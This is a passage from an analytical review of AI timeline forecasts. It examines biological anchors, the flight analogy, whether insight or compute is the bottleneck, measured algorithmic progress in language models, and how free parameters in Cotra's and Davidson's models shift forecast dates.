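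### Energy efficiency as a rival variable

A forecaster in 1890 could have compared birds and machines by energy efficiency instead. AI Impacts (2020) compared two animals and ten aircraft by the distance they travel per unit of energy. It also compared them by that distance multiplied by their mass, so that moving a heavier load counts for more.

| Flyer | Mass × distance per unit of energy (kg·m per joule) | Distance per unit of energy (metres per kilojoule) |
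|---|---|---|
| Monarch butterfly | 0.21 | 350,000 |
| Wandering albatross | 2.2 | 240 |
| Wright Flyer | 0.042 | 0.13 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.61 | 0.0021 |
| Airbus Zephyr S | 111.7 | 1,490 |

By the first measure, the albatross is about fifty times as efficient as the Wright Flyer and nearly four times as efficient as a jumbo jet. Someone who expected powered flight only when machines matched the albatross's efficiency would have predicted it generations too late. By the second measure, one kilojoule carries a monarch butterfly 350 kilometres and a jumbo jet about two millimetres, mostly because the butterfly weighs less than a gram.

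In the earlier version of AI Impacts' comparison, *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?*, the albatross and the butterfly both beat every machine on distance per unit of energy. In 2022, AI Impacts added the Zephyr, a solar-powered drone, and it now concludes that engineers beat evolution on the measure that counts mass. But the Zephyr's figure is too high to be a true energy efficiency, because it would require a lift-to-drag ratio of about 1,100, and the best gliders reach about 70. AI Impacts says its scores leave out energy gained from air currents and sunlight, which probably explains the figure. Without the Zephyr, the albatross comes first on the measure that counts mass, though the jumbo jet beats the butterfly.

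Kokotajlo uses the inefficiency of aircraft in his own argument. A bird that wasted as much energy as an aeroplane would soon die, yet aeroplanes are extremely useful because people can supply the fuel. He thinks the same may be true of AI systems that need far more data than a person does. The best reply he can think of is that transformative AI would have to do jobs such as running a company, which it can't practise millions of times, and that decades of research have not produced machines that learn as quickly as people. He answers that a sceptic in 1895 could have made equally plausible arguments about energy efficiency and control. Aircraft turned out not to need energy efficiency, and control was easier than it looked.

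The inefficiency of aircraft is good evidence that engineers can do without some of the things that evolution does well. It also shows that a biological figure can be accurate and relevant to survival but useless for forecasting a machine. Anyone who uses a biological anchor therefore needs a reason to think computation is more like power-to-weight ratio than like energy efficiency. One such reason is that AI has improved as developers have used more computation, though this doesn't establish which biological total to aim for.

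Flight may also be easier to achieve than intelligence. One reader of Kokotajlo's essay pointed out that birds, bats, insects and pterosaurs all evolved flight separately, while only one species has evolved human-level intelligence. This suggests that there are perhaps fewer ways to achieve such intelligence than to fly. The evidence is weak because the first species to become that intelligent may have prevented others from following.

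An aeroplane only has to fly, which is one of many things a bird does. Aeroplanes can't find their own food or land on a branch, and most need a runway. People counted the Wright Flyer as a success because it carried a pilot through the air under control. An AI system as narrow as an aeroplane would not count as AGI, though it might still be transformative if one of its few abilities was doing research.

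### Other inventions with natural counterparts

Kokotajlo calls flight weak evidence that AI will arrive when developers reach his milestone. He would take it much more seriously if other inventions had followed the same pattern, and he asks for a proper study. A year earlier, AI Impacts' *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* (2019) had announced a project to look for such patterns, but the project had no results yet. Its case study on flight measures how well machines perform against animals, but doesn't cover whether biology could have been used to forecast the date of an invention.

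The informal survey behind Cotra's reference points also covers other technologies, and estimates that machines typically need 100 to 1,000 times as much energy or mass as their biological counterparts. Cotra's 2.5 orders of magnitude is the middle of this range. A dialysis machine, for example, draws 2 to 3 kilowatts for about ten hours a week, or roughly 170 watts on average. The survey's guess for a pair of kidneys is about half a watt, less than 1/300 of that. By its estimates, artificial hearts use 10 to 100 times as much energy as real ones, and cameras perform 1,000 to 10,000 times worse than the human eye for the power they use. Solar panels convert sunlight slightly more efficiently than leaves, but take about 10,000 times as long to repay the energy used to make them.

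These gaps depend on which devices the survey includes. A dialysis machine has to do almost exactly what a kidney does, for a body that evolved with kidneys. Machines would be ahead by enormous factors in a survey that compared how much cargo a bird and an aeroplane can carry, or how quickly a person and a calculator can multiply. An AI that does scientific research might be more like the calculator than the artificial organ, because it needs to produce good science without having to replace part of a human body. The survey's conclusion includes the caveat that a representative sample is hard to define.

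The dates in the survey don't obviously follow Kokotajlo's pattern. Dialysis became reasonably economical in the 1960s and solar panels became practical at about the same time, although both were still far behind nature in energy use or cost. A forecast that they would become practical only when they matched biology would have been much too late. But energy efficiency may have been the wrong variable for them, as it was for aircraft, and the survey doesn't look for a better one.

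Nuclear fusion, which another reader suggested, illustrates the opposite error. A fusion reactor's natural counterpart is a star, and temperature is an obvious candidate for the key variable. Experimental reactors passed the temperature of the Sun's core, about 15 million degrees, decades ago, but no fusion plant yet supplies electricity to the public. Reactors also have to confine the hot gas well enough and long enough to get more energy out than they use. Someone who looked only at temperature would have expected fusion power far too early.

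Nobody has shown that flight is typical of inventions. A fair test would choose the key variable for each invention without looking at when it arrived, and would include inventions people are still waiting for. Kokotajlo's guess about engines partly meets the first condition, since he made it before he had the data, but he already knew the date of the Wrights' flight.

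## Whether insight or compute is the bottleneck

In 1903 a successful aircraft needed a light enough engine and a builder who knew how to control the aircraft. Yudkowsky thinks of AGI in a similar way. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he expects AGI to arrive when developers have as much hardware as they need to build it. He argues that forecasters can plot how much hardware developers have, but not how much they need.

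### Yudkowsky's three factors

Three symbols make the model easier to follow:

- H(t) is the computation that an AI project can obtain in year t.
- K(t) is what researchers know in year t about minds and algorithms.
- R(K) is the least computation with which people who know K could build AGI.

AGI becomes possible in the first year in which:

H(t) ≥ R(K(t))

The compute available for AI rises as computers get cheaper. The compute AI requires falls as knowledge grows, because researchers rarely lose a better method once they have found it. Yudkowsky therefore expects available compute to reach the requirement eventually, but he sees no way to work out when. Nobody has a good measure of researchers' knowledge or knows how much compute AI would require at any given level of it, including today's.

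Suppose, for illustration, that the available compute, H, starts at 10^24 FLOP and grows tenfold every two years, while the required compute, R, stays at 10^30. H reaches R after twelve years. If a discovery in the third year cuts R to 10^26, H reaches it after four. H grows identically in both cases, so even a perfect forecast of H could not distinguish between them.

Yudkowsky makes the same point with a joke he calls Moore's Law of Mad Science, in which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. If the law were true, the smartest people had an IQ of 190, and a forecaster estimated that destroying the world currently takes 200, the forecast would be 15 years. But the 200 is a guess, so the forecast is worthless, and estimating the 200 in several different ways would not fix that. He thinks a biological anchor is the same kind of guess. The comparison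 is a little unfair, since brains are working examples of general intelligence, while there is no example of anyone destroying the world.

Cotra's report fits the same scheme. She replaces R(K(t)) with a starting value and a steady decline:

R(t) = R(2020) × 2^(−(t − 2020) ÷ 2.5)

The 2.5 stands for Cotra's halving time of two to three years. The formula uses the date in place of K. Yudkowsky rejects the starting value because it comes from biology. He also rejects the steady decline, because the formula describes the same method needing less compute over time, and he expects the builders of AGI to use a different method. He doesn't believe they will ever run ten trillion rounds of training on a network with 300 trillion parameters.

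Adam Shimi, who defended Yudkowsky in the comments, argued that anyone who really knew how to turn computation into AGI would know how to build it, and that AGI would then be very close. The Wright brothers' experience partly supports this, since they had worked out much of their design by the time they could say how heavy an engine they could accept. But an estimate based on bird muscle would have been roughly right without that design work.

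### From evolution's cost towards one brain's

Yudkowsky also offers a way to think about R for people who insist on using biology. He imagines giving researchers an unlimited computer and asks how much computation they would use to get AGI quickly with only what they know. Researchers in 1960 might have known so little that the method requiring the least computation was to imitate evolution, by running a huge tournament among computer programs until intelligent ones appeared. He estimates that this would take 10^43 operations.

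By 2021 researchers had gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks. It calculates which small change to each parameter would reduce the network's error, makes those changes, and repeats. This is far more efficient than trying random changes and keeping the good ones. Yudkowsky says it moved the compute requirement about ten orders of magnitude away from the amount evolution used and towards the amount a single brain uses. He expects further discoveries to move it in the same direction.

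If we take Cotra's lifetime figure of 10^24 FLOP for a single brain, the full gap is 19 orders of magnitude, and gradient descent has closed about half of it.

A fall of ten orders of magnitude between 1960 and 2021 means one halving every 1.8 years, only slightly faster than Cotra assumed. Her average rate was therefore reasonable by Yudkowsky's own numbers. He disagrees with her about how the gains arrive. If they come from a few discoveries whose timing nobody can predict, the average would be the same as for a steady decline, but a forecaster couldn't rely on it over the next ten or twenty years.

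These numbers deserve little weight, since the ten orders of magnitude come from comparing two estimates that Yudkowsky considers worthless. He admits that the whole picture is a clever argument meant to give a slightly better answer to people who are making a mistake, and he advises against using it to guess when the next shift will come. He also doesn't think the brain's compute is a minimum. To gauge how far R could fall, he imagines a textbook from the future that explains how to build AI on a home computer from 1995.

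Kokotajlo replied that Cotra's framework already does what Yudkowsky recommends. Her anchors do range from the compute used in one human lifetime to that used in all of evolution, and her estimate of the compute required falls over time. But her model has no term for a discovery that lowers the requirement by several orders of magnitude at once. A user can allow for such a discovery only by choosing a lower starting value or a faster decline.

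### Shulman's reply and the bitter lesson

In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, Carl Shulman defends the emphasis on hardware. He names computation, research labour and time as inputs to AI progress. Historically, computation has grown by many orders of magnitude and labour by only a few. Shulman would use all three inputs in a forecast, but he thinks computation deserves the most attention because it has changed the most.

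He adds that more computation helps researchers find better methods, because they can run more experiments and because methods that work only at a large scale become worth developing. If he is right, K depends partly on H. A graph of hardware then also contains some information about knowledge, so Yudkowsky's second factor is less hidden than Yudkowsky suggests.

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, objected to the comparison of growth rates. Even a constant number of researchers will improve algorithms every year. A field that employs 1,000 people for thirty years has no growth in labour, but it has accumulated 30,000 person-years of work. Another reader pointed out that computation has become far cheaper while wages have risen, so laboratories would buy more computation per researcher even if ideas mattered as much as before.

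Shulman accepted that when two inputs rise together, the trend alone can't show which one mattered more. He relied instead on experiments that run old software on new hardware and new software on old, and on sudden changes such as the arrival of graphics chips that researchers could program for general use. In his judgement, this evidence tends to show that more of the progress came from hardware.

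Kosoy then asked whether anyone could make Eliza, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, rival GPT-3 by scaling it up. Mark Xu, another commenter, suggested that every algorithm has a range in which extra computation improves it, and that returns fall steeply beyond this range. In his view, a new algorithm performs about as well as the old one within the old one's range, and mainly extends that range. Xu therefore credits most of the later improvement to hardware, even though the new algorithm made it possible. This choice is partly a convention, since the extra hardware would have achieved very little without the new algorithm, and one could credit the algorithm instead.

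Yudkowsky's best example of hardware that nobody could use is the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest to predict how people would rate films. The winning entry in 2007 averaged the predictions of 107 separate models. The team didn't train one much larger network, as a researcher today would expect, because in 2007 wider networks helped little and deeper ones did not work. The competitors therefore had no standard way to turn far more computation into better predictions.

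People who side with Shulman often cite *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. Sutton argued that researchers keep building their own understanding of a problem into their programs, and that general methods that use growing computation, chiefly search and learning, keep overtaking those programs. His examples include chess and Go. Shimi notes, however, that the lesson favours one kind of insight over another, since someone still has to discover the general method. The Netflix competitors already believed in learning from large amounts of data, but that did not lead them to deep learning.

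### Two tests of the multiplier

Cotra's formula treats knowledge as a multiplier on computation. If that is right, old methods with enough extra computation should match any modern result. Yudkowsky proposes two cases to show how implausible this is.

One example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It uses the transformer, a 2017 network design that lets a model relate all the words in a passage to one another at once. At Cotra's rate, two years of progress should roughly halve the computation needed, so someone limited to pre-transformer methods should have been able to match GPT-2 with about twice the computation.

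His other case is AlphaGo, which reached professional level about ten years after 2006. The same rate implies that a program using 2006 methods could play professional Go if it had 8 to 16 times as much computation as AlphaGo. But in 2006 researchers were only beginning to find ways to train networks with several layers.

Kokotajlo guessed that Cotra would call her halving time an average, with faster progress on some tasks. Cotra replied that she defines the requirement differently. She imagines a team about the size of AlphaGo's, in a given year, with practically unlimited money and two to five years to work. The requirement for that year is the amount of computation the team would buy to carry out the best plan it could find. She thought such a team could have matched the GPT models a couple of years early with somewhat more computation, and AlphaGo several years early with significantly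 more, though she wasn't sure of the ratios.

This answers the tests as Yudkowsky wrote them, because he forbids any new technique and her team is free to invent some. A team that started in 2015 might have come up with the transformer. But the definition is very hard to check, since K now depends on what a hypothetical group of well-funded researchers would have thought of.

The closest anyone has come to running the Go test is a chess experiment commissioned by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. It compared Fritz, the program that won the 1995 computer chess championship, with Stockfish 8, a much later program. Christiano chose this version because later ones use neural networks, and he wanted to compare only the computation that programs use while playing. He found that a team could have won in 1995 while spending about 50 times less on computation if it had modern software,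 and far more than 1,000 times less if it had modern hardware.

A factor of 50 over about twenty years is one halving every three and a half years, which is slower than Cotra's rate. But when Christiano asked what it takes to play at the 2015 level, he got the opposite result. Software looked far more important than hardware, because nobody could realistically scale the old program up that far.

Charlie Steiner used a rough formula to show how both results can hold. He guessed from the graphs that a program's rating grows like log(log(C)) + t, where C is computation and t is time spent improving the software. If C grows exponentially, log(C) is proportional to t, so the rating grows like log(t) + t, and its rate of growth is 1/t + 1. The 1/t is hardware's contribution, which shrinks over time, while software's contribution stays constant, so hardware dominates early progress and software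 dominates later. Steiner ignored all the constants and didn't take the formula very seriously, but it shows why a single exchange rate between software and hardware may not exist.

### Measurements of algorithmic progress

Researchers have since measured how much compute better methods save in training language models. If an old method needs C FLOP to reach a given performance and a new method needs C/f(C), the gain from the new method is f(C). If knowledge simply multiplies the effect of compute, f(C) is the same for every C.

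*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, used data on hundreds of past models to estimate a 22,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Cotra's halving time would give a gain of only 21-fold over the same period. The study's main model treated the gain as a multiplier. Ho and colleagues also tried versions in which the benefit of a larger model or more data increased over time, but found the effect negligible.

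Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, came to a different conclusion by training networks themselves. They started with a small transformer and swapped out its modern parts one by one to see how much more computation it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most parts made less than a twofold difference. All the changes together, including the step from older networks to transformers, made a 7.9-fold difference, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7.

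They then compared transformers of various sizes with long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), an older design that reads text one word at a time and carries a memory forward. The transformers needed less computation to reach the same performance, and this advantage grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as the standard of performance rose. The researchers estimated from fitted curves that it was about 77-fold at the amounts of computation typical of 2017. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for 2023, even an early version of the transformer would need 352 times less computation than an LSTM.

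A new method's advantage over an old one can grow without any new discovery if the two improve at different rates as developers scale them up. Suppose the old method needs C^1.2 units of computation to match what the new one does with C. The new method is then ten times more efficient when it uses 10^5 units, and a hundred times more efficient when it uses 10^10.

Gundlach and colleagues found a second gain of this kind in how developers divide computation between a larger network and more training data. A 2020 rule favoured larger networks. A 2022 study of a model called Chinchilla showed that developers should increase both in proportion, which saves a factor of 3.7 at the 2023 level. Everything else they counted adds a factor of 2.6. The total is about 3,360:

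| Estimate | Period | Reduction in training computation |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption, halving every 2.5 years | 2012–2023 | 21-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, for training runs of 10^16 FLOP | 2012–2023 | Perhaps 20-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, for training runs of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 2012–2023 | 3,360-fold |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2012–2023 | 22,000-fold |
| Hernandez and Brown, image recognition | 2012–2019 | 44-fold |

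Cotra's rate is about right for tiny models but much too slow for large ones, and her forecast is about very large models. For image recognition, her rate would have given a factor of seven.

The figure of 3,360 is extrapolated from experiments whose largest network had 29 million parameters, so a small error in the fitted curves would become a large one at 10^22 FLOP. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The count stops at 2023 and leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that these models brought about the same gain as a tenfold increase in training computation.

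The earlier figure of 22,000 may be too high. Newer models tend to be larger, so a statistical study can count gains from size as gains from better methods. Gundlach and colleagues mention a critic who thinks correcting for this could lower the estimate by about a factor of ten, which would bring it close to their own. The correlation between date and size may also explain why the 2024 study found no sign of gains that grow with scale.

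In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated the ability of 179 models from 1,324 scores on 38 tests. They assumed that a model's chance of success depends on the gap between its ability and the test's difficulty. This puts GPT-4 and GPT-5 on one scale, even though the hardest tests for GPT-4 are easy for GPT-5. Their estimates of algorithmic progress were higher than those of earlier work but broadly consistent with it. Unlike Gundlach's count, their data include reasoning models.

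Yudkowsky's GPT-2 test now has an approximate answer. GPT-2 dates from between 2017 and 2023, so Gundlach's curves suggest that an LSTM would have needed around a hundred times as much computation, or more, to match it. Yudkowsky was right to doubt Cotra's rate, which implied twice as much. But he picked a starting point just before the transformer, the largest single improvement in the record. If he had allowed the transformer and excluded only what came later, a factor of two might have looked about right.

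Kokotajlo suggested a similar pattern in reply to Shimi. He thought progress was probably slower than Cotra's rate in ordinary times and much faster during occasional breakthroughs, with an average somewhat above hers. Yudkowsky's example of a possible breakthrough was mixture-of-experts, which uses only part of a network for each input. He said that even a modest shift like this would upset Cotra's calculation if it cut costs by more than half over two years. Gundlach and colleagues credit it with a factor of two, which by itself is just short of that threshold.

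### Why gains that grow with scale matter to both sides

Gundlach's results support Yudkowsky's view that a few ideas matter a great deal. The transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for 88% of the gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. The steady trend that statistical studies report may largely reflect steady growth in spending. The computation used to train notable models grew about fourfold a year, and the transformer's advantage grew with it, so the effect of one idea from 2017 looks like years of continuous discovery.

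The measured rate also depends on the baseline. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers seems to gain 63% in efficiency every year when compared with LSTMs, but it stays just twice as efficient as ordinary transformers. Extending the 63% into the future therefore predicts improvement over a design that nobody uses any more, and is weak evidence of how quickly researchers will improve on the current one.

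But the same results also support Shulman. At the smallest scale in Gundlach's study, all the improvements tested, including the transformer, together gave less than an eightfold gain. A researcher who had thought of the transformer in 1990 would have gained little from it and might not have noticed that it was special. Some valuable methods may look worse than existing ones in small experiments. Researchers therefore need large amounts of computation to recognise the best ideas as well as to use them. If hardware stopped growing, much of what is counted as algorithmic progress would probably stop too.

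*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) applies this to the possibility that AI systems take over AI research. Economists usually write capability as algorithms multiplied by training computation, or C = A × T. They can't observe A directly, so they attribute to it whatever improvement T doesn't explain. The paper considers an extreme alternative in which better algorithms help only as long as T is greater than A. Automated researchers could then greatly improve algorithms but see little benefit until somebody built enough computers. The paper treats as conclusively established that past algorithmic gains were greater at large scales. That is a strong claim to rest on evidence like Gundlach's, which comes from small networks, and nobody has shown that the extreme alternative is correct.

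Cotra's medium-horizon figure of 3 × 10^34 FLOP is more than twelve orders of magnitude above the largest scale in Gundlach's estimates. A future design that improves faster with scale than the transformer does could reduce that figure by far more than any rate measured so far would imply. If no such design exists, the remaining small improvements might reduce it by less than she assumed. Forecasters can't tell from the past rate of improvement which of these will happen.

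### Whether AGI needs new ideas

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, holds one of the strongest current versions of the view that knowledge is the bottleneck. He thinks the cortex, the brain's outer layer, runs a single learning algorithm that is much the same everywhere and starts from random settings. The instructions for the whole brain must fit in a small genome, and evolution had little time to change them between apes and people. Yet humans used this one design to invent farming, science and rockets. Byrnes infers that there is a fairly simple, very powerful method that researchers haven't found.

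Byrnes guesses that AI built this way could match a person on roughly one gaming graphics card, even for training. In Yudkowsky's terms, that would mean H passed the requirement long ago and only K is missing, so no graph of computing power can predict when such AI will arrive. Byrnes's guess about the hardware comes largely from his view of what the brain computes, so he uses a biological anchor to estimate the amount of computation but not to predict the date.

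Critics doubt that the missing method is so simple. One thinks much of the brain's design may depend on machinery in the cell that the genome doesn't describe. Another notes that several alternatives to the transformer match it without clearly beating it, and concludes that most of the gains come from scale. That evidence is ambiguous, because these designs might all share a limitation that a brain-like method would avoid.

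If large language models stall, it is also unclear why a better method should turn up soon, since neuroscientists have studied the brain for a long time. One answer is that human-scale experiments are becoming cheap. One of Byrnes's readers estimates that a human lifetime's worth of computation costs about $200,000 and will cost about $30,000 within five years. This is close to Moravec's 1998 argument that AI would come when many people could afford to experiment with enough computing power. On this argument, hardware affects when AI arrives even if the final system needs very little of it.

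Other prominent researchers want new ideas for different reasons. Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer, argues that predicting text won't produce human-level intelligence, because people learn mostly by watching and acting in a physical world. He favours systems that learn to predict the consequences of actions. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in a 2025 interview that the field was moving from an age of scaling back to an age of research, since current models generalise much worse than people do. He still expects that research to use very large computers. Sutton has also become a critic of language models, because he thinks they depend too heavily on what people have written. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, in line with his bitter lesson.

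People who expect current methods to be enough point to steady progress. On the scale that Ho and colleagues built, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year up to late 2025, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The trend had not flattened by then, despite sceptics' expectations. Some supporters add that language models only have to become good enough at research to discover the next design.

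How much automated researchers would achieve depends on the next design. If its advantage appears only at great scale, as the transformer's did, they would still have to wait for more computing power. If Byrnes is right, they could build it on existing hardware. The trend doesn't make Yudkowsky's third factor any better known. Ho and colleagues can extend their line to a score of about 4.4 in October 2028, but nobody knows what score AGI would have.

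## Whether any compute target can be made to fit

Since nobody knows how much computation AGI needs, Cotra built her figure from several smaller estimates. Yudkowsky suspected that this gave her enough freedom to reach a date that already sounded reasonable. In his dialogue, when told that her median is 2050, he says he had been wondering what "tunable underdetermined parameters" let the model match the thirty years of Platt's law so exactly. Karnofsky quotes the remark in his *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* and thinks it exaggerates how closely her forecast matches the law.

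### The free choices

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, put his own values into Cotra's model in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022). His values and hers show how much room each choice leaves. A forecaster makes the choices in roughly this order:

1. Which biological quantity to use. One human lifetime comes to 10^24 FLOP before any adjustment, and all of evolution to 10^41.
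2. How to convert it. Carlsmith's main range for the brain's rate covers four orders of magnitude, which Cotra's formula for a brain-sized network turns into about seven in the training total.
3. How much to adjust for inefficiency. Cotra allowed the AI model ten times the brain's rate. Hobbhahn allowed it about a third of the brain's rate, because he thinks a brain has to be larger than a machine would, to make up for how little data a person learns from. His choice lowers the training total about 500-fold.
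4. How long the tasks are. Cotra's typical horizons run from half a minute to a year, a factor of a million.
5. How fast methods improve. If the requirement halves every two and a half years, as Cotra roughly assumed, it falls about 250-fold in twenty years. If it halves every year and a half, which is close to Hobbhahn's value, it falls about 10,000-fold.
6. How to weight the results. Cotra gave the evolution and genome anchors 10% each. Hobbhahn gave them 3% and 1%.

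With Hobbhahn's best guesses, the median moved from about 2052 to about 2036. A more aggressive set of values gave about 2032.

Cotra also had to decide how to interpret the result. Her model estimates when one expensive route to transformative AI becomes affordable, and that estimate could be too late because somebody might find a cheaper route earlier. But she saw other distortions that could make it too early, so she treated the output as a rough central estimate. In a passage Karnofsky quotes, she admits to "mentally running together a large cloud of heterogeneous considerations" in making that judgement.

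Every long-range forecast involves choices like these, and evidence narrows some more than others. Forecasters had decades of data on the price of computation but almost none on how long a transformative model's training tasks would have to be.

### From one target to the next

In Yudkowsky's history of the method, the compute target changes with each forecast. Moravec used the computation needed to run a brain, a 2006 forecaster used the computation needed to evolve one, and Cotra mainly used the computation needed to train a brain-sized network.

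In the dialogue, the Open Philanthropy character thinks Moravec made an obvious error by leaving out training. Yudkowsky replies that the error seems obvious only to someone who has known no AI method but deep learning. The same character says that the evolution figure was, in hindsight, an overestimate, because gradient descent takes less compute than evolutionary search, and doubts that anyone could have known this in advance. Yudkowsky answers that he dismissed the figure in 2006 without foreseeing gradient descent. He worries that each forecaster uses the methods of the day to correct the last one, and then assumes that those methods will produce AGI.

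Replacing a target is fine if there is a good reason for the new one. By 2020 developers knew from experience that training a model takes vastly more computation than running it, and that knowledge did not depend on what date it implied for AI. One of Cotra's adjustments, however, resembles moving a target after a miss. She cut the probability of very low requirements because no company had yet built transformative AI with that much computation. This is a reasonable way to learn from evidence, but it means that when a low target's date passes without transformative AI, probability shifts from that target to higher ones.

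Hobbhahn thought Cotra had cut too much, and found it conceivable that a model like GPT-5 would be transformative. OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, and it has not changed the world on the scale of the industrial revolution, so Cotra's caution has held up so far.

Horizons may be getting replaced in a similar way. In a 2026 Astral Codex Ten post, Alexander ruled out the short-horizon version because, according to the testing organisation METR, AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours. He also thought a horizon of years was unlikely, and cited a guess of between a few weeks and a few months. But METR measures how long a person would need for a task that a trained model can do, while Cotra's horizon is how long it takes during training to tell whether the model is improving. A model that learned mainly by predicting the next word, which has a very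 short horizon in Cotra's sense, may still do tasks that take people hours, so METR's results, if anything, favour the short-horizon version.

### Crossing twelve orders of magnitude

GPT-3 used roughly 10^23 FLOP, and Cotra's medium-horizon figure is 3 × 10^34, so developers had to cross between eleven and twelve orders of magnitude. Alexander rounds this to twelve. If effective compute grows by the same factor every year, the time needed is:

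years = 12 ÷ log10(growth factor per year)

For a factor of 3.6, the logarithm is 0.556 and the crossing takes about 22 years. For a factor of 10.7, it is 1.029 and the crossing takes about 12. Alexander gives 3.6 as the growth that Cotra and Davidson expected and 10.7 as the growth that Epoch AI measured. He took the comparison from John Crox's 2025 review of Davidson's model. (He also gives 3.6 as the measured growth in physical computation alone, which is a different quantity.)

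Crox's review, *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, reports a wider gap, with growth of about 2.5 times a year in Davidson's original model and about 12 times a year in Epoch's data.

| Growth in effective compute | Factor per year | Years to cross twelve orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's original model, according to Crox | 2.5 | 30 |
| Cotra's and Davidson's expectation, according to Alexander | 3.6 | 22 |
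| Epoch's measurements, according to Alexander | 10.7 | 12 |
| Epoch's measurements, according to Crox | 12 | 11 |

The two accounts give nearly the same measured rate, but their forecasts differ by eight years. Cotra's rates after 2025, with spending doubling every two years and the other two inputs each halving costs every two and a half years, combine to a growth factor of about 2.5 a year. Thirty years from 2020 is 2050, close to her median, though this calculation leaves out the faster spending growth she expected before 2025 and the ceiling she set for later years.

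Alexander argues that the choice of horizon hardly matters over such a distance. But Cotra's short-horizon and long-horizon versions are seven orders of magnitude apart. At growth of 3.6 times a year, closing that gap takes almost thirteen years, longer than the ten years that correcting the growth rate saves. The horizon makes little difference to her median only because the medium-horizon version, which has the largest weight, lies between the other two.

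### One study and one adjustment

Cotra wrote that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main part of her model. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to reach a fixed accuracy halved about every 16 months. She knew of one other attempt to measure such progress across several fields, a 2013 study by Katja Grace, but relied on a colleague's summary of it.

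She then lengthened the halving time to between 2 and 3.5 years, according to Hobbhahn. She reasoned that researchers can aim directly at a narrow test such as image recognition, but not at a transformative model that did not exist. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She said there was "massive room for judgment" and expected many readers to choose a different number.

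Both the study and Cotra's adjustment to it made the forecast later. In Alexander's figures, expected growth of 3.6 times a year includes a factor of 1.3 from better methods and about 2.8 from physical computation. If Cotra had used the study's 16-month halving time unchanged, methods would have improved by a factor of 1.7 a year and the crossing would have taken 18 years instead of 22. With Epoch's measured factor of 3.0, it would have taken 13. Her adjustment accounts for about four years of that nine-year difference, and the study for the other five. Alexander thinks the study measured slower progress because it used an easy task, where researchers had already found the simplest gains, rather than one at the frontier of AI.

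The blogger Nostalgebraist had pointed to the weakness of this input, algorithmic progress, before anyone had the later data, but he mentioned it almost in passing, as another reason to distrust Cotra's numbers. He didn't mind her admitting how little time she had spent on it, but thought she had spent her time on the wrong things. His main criticism was that her model was an elaborate wrapper for the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. He found that if hardware stopped improving, the model still gave a 34% chance of transformative AI by 2100, compared with almost 80% in her forecast. The assumed improvement in hardware, about seven orders of magnitude, therefore adds roughly 45 percentage points, which matters a great deal for the end of the century but doesn't make the rest of the model a wrapper.

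Alexander rejects the argument about hardware because AGI now looks likely to arrive before computing stops getting cheaper. He accepts the broader point that a complicated model can depend on one or two guesses.

### What Crox changed

In a review, Crox tests the reply that a forecaster can replace a bad input with a measured one. Davidson's model originally gave 2040 for AI that could automate the whole economy. When Crox put in Epoch's growth rates, with some cautious assumptions about how to enter them, the date moved to late 2034.

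He also lowered the target. Davidson had assumed that full automation would take 10^36 FLOP with 2022 methods, about six orders of magnitude more than automating 1% of tasks. Crox judged that the best systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and he estimated their effective compute at about 10^27 FLOP. He extrapolated from there to 2 × 10^32 FLOP for full automation. This change alone moved the date from 2040 to 2032, and the two changes together moved it to late 2028. The mean date across his central, aggressive and conservative scenarios was 2030.

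Epoch's growth rates move the forecast from Davidson's model only to 2034. Alexander says Crox gets 2030 by recalculating the model with Epoch's numbers, but the rest of the move depends on the 2.5% figure, a change that Crox himself calls "more debatable". Crox says the figure is hard to establish from data and that the true share might be 0.25% or 15%, either of which would change the forecast substantially.

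Correcting the measured inputs gives a definite new answer, several years earlier than the old one. But Crox reached his headline date through another free choice. One advantage of this choice over a biological anchor is that researchers can re-estimate the automated share every year and see whether it rises as he expected.

### Sensitivity

Three faults can make people say that a model will give any answer. A model is sensitive if plausible changes to its inputs change the result a lot. A forecaster fits a model by choosing the inputs after seeing the answer. A forecast is unfalsifiable if no observation could count against it. A weather forecast is very sensitive to the starting measurements, but meteorologists don't choose those measurements to get the forecast they want, and within days anyone can check whether the forecast was right.

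Cotra's model is sensitive to its inputs. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* (2026) explains when rough estimates can still be useful in such a model. If someone multiplies five guesses, each wrong by about a factor of two in a random direction, some of the errors cancel and the product is typically wrong by less than a factor of five. But one very bad guess ruins the result. Cotra's horizon length could be wrong by a factor of a thousand in either direction, and estimating the other inputs more carefully can't fix that.

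Alexander argues in defence that the most extreme anchors cancel out, so keeping only the medium-horizon version barely changes her dates. *Contra Alexander's half defence* responds with the deliberately absurd example of an economist who forecasts 2.5% growth, with the return of Christ at the bottom of the range and helpful aliens at the top. Those extremes also cancel out, but no prime minister would trust the forecast. This is a fair warning about averages, though bad extremes don't prove that the middle estimate is bad. The medium-horizon version needs separate evidence because averaging doesn't provide any.

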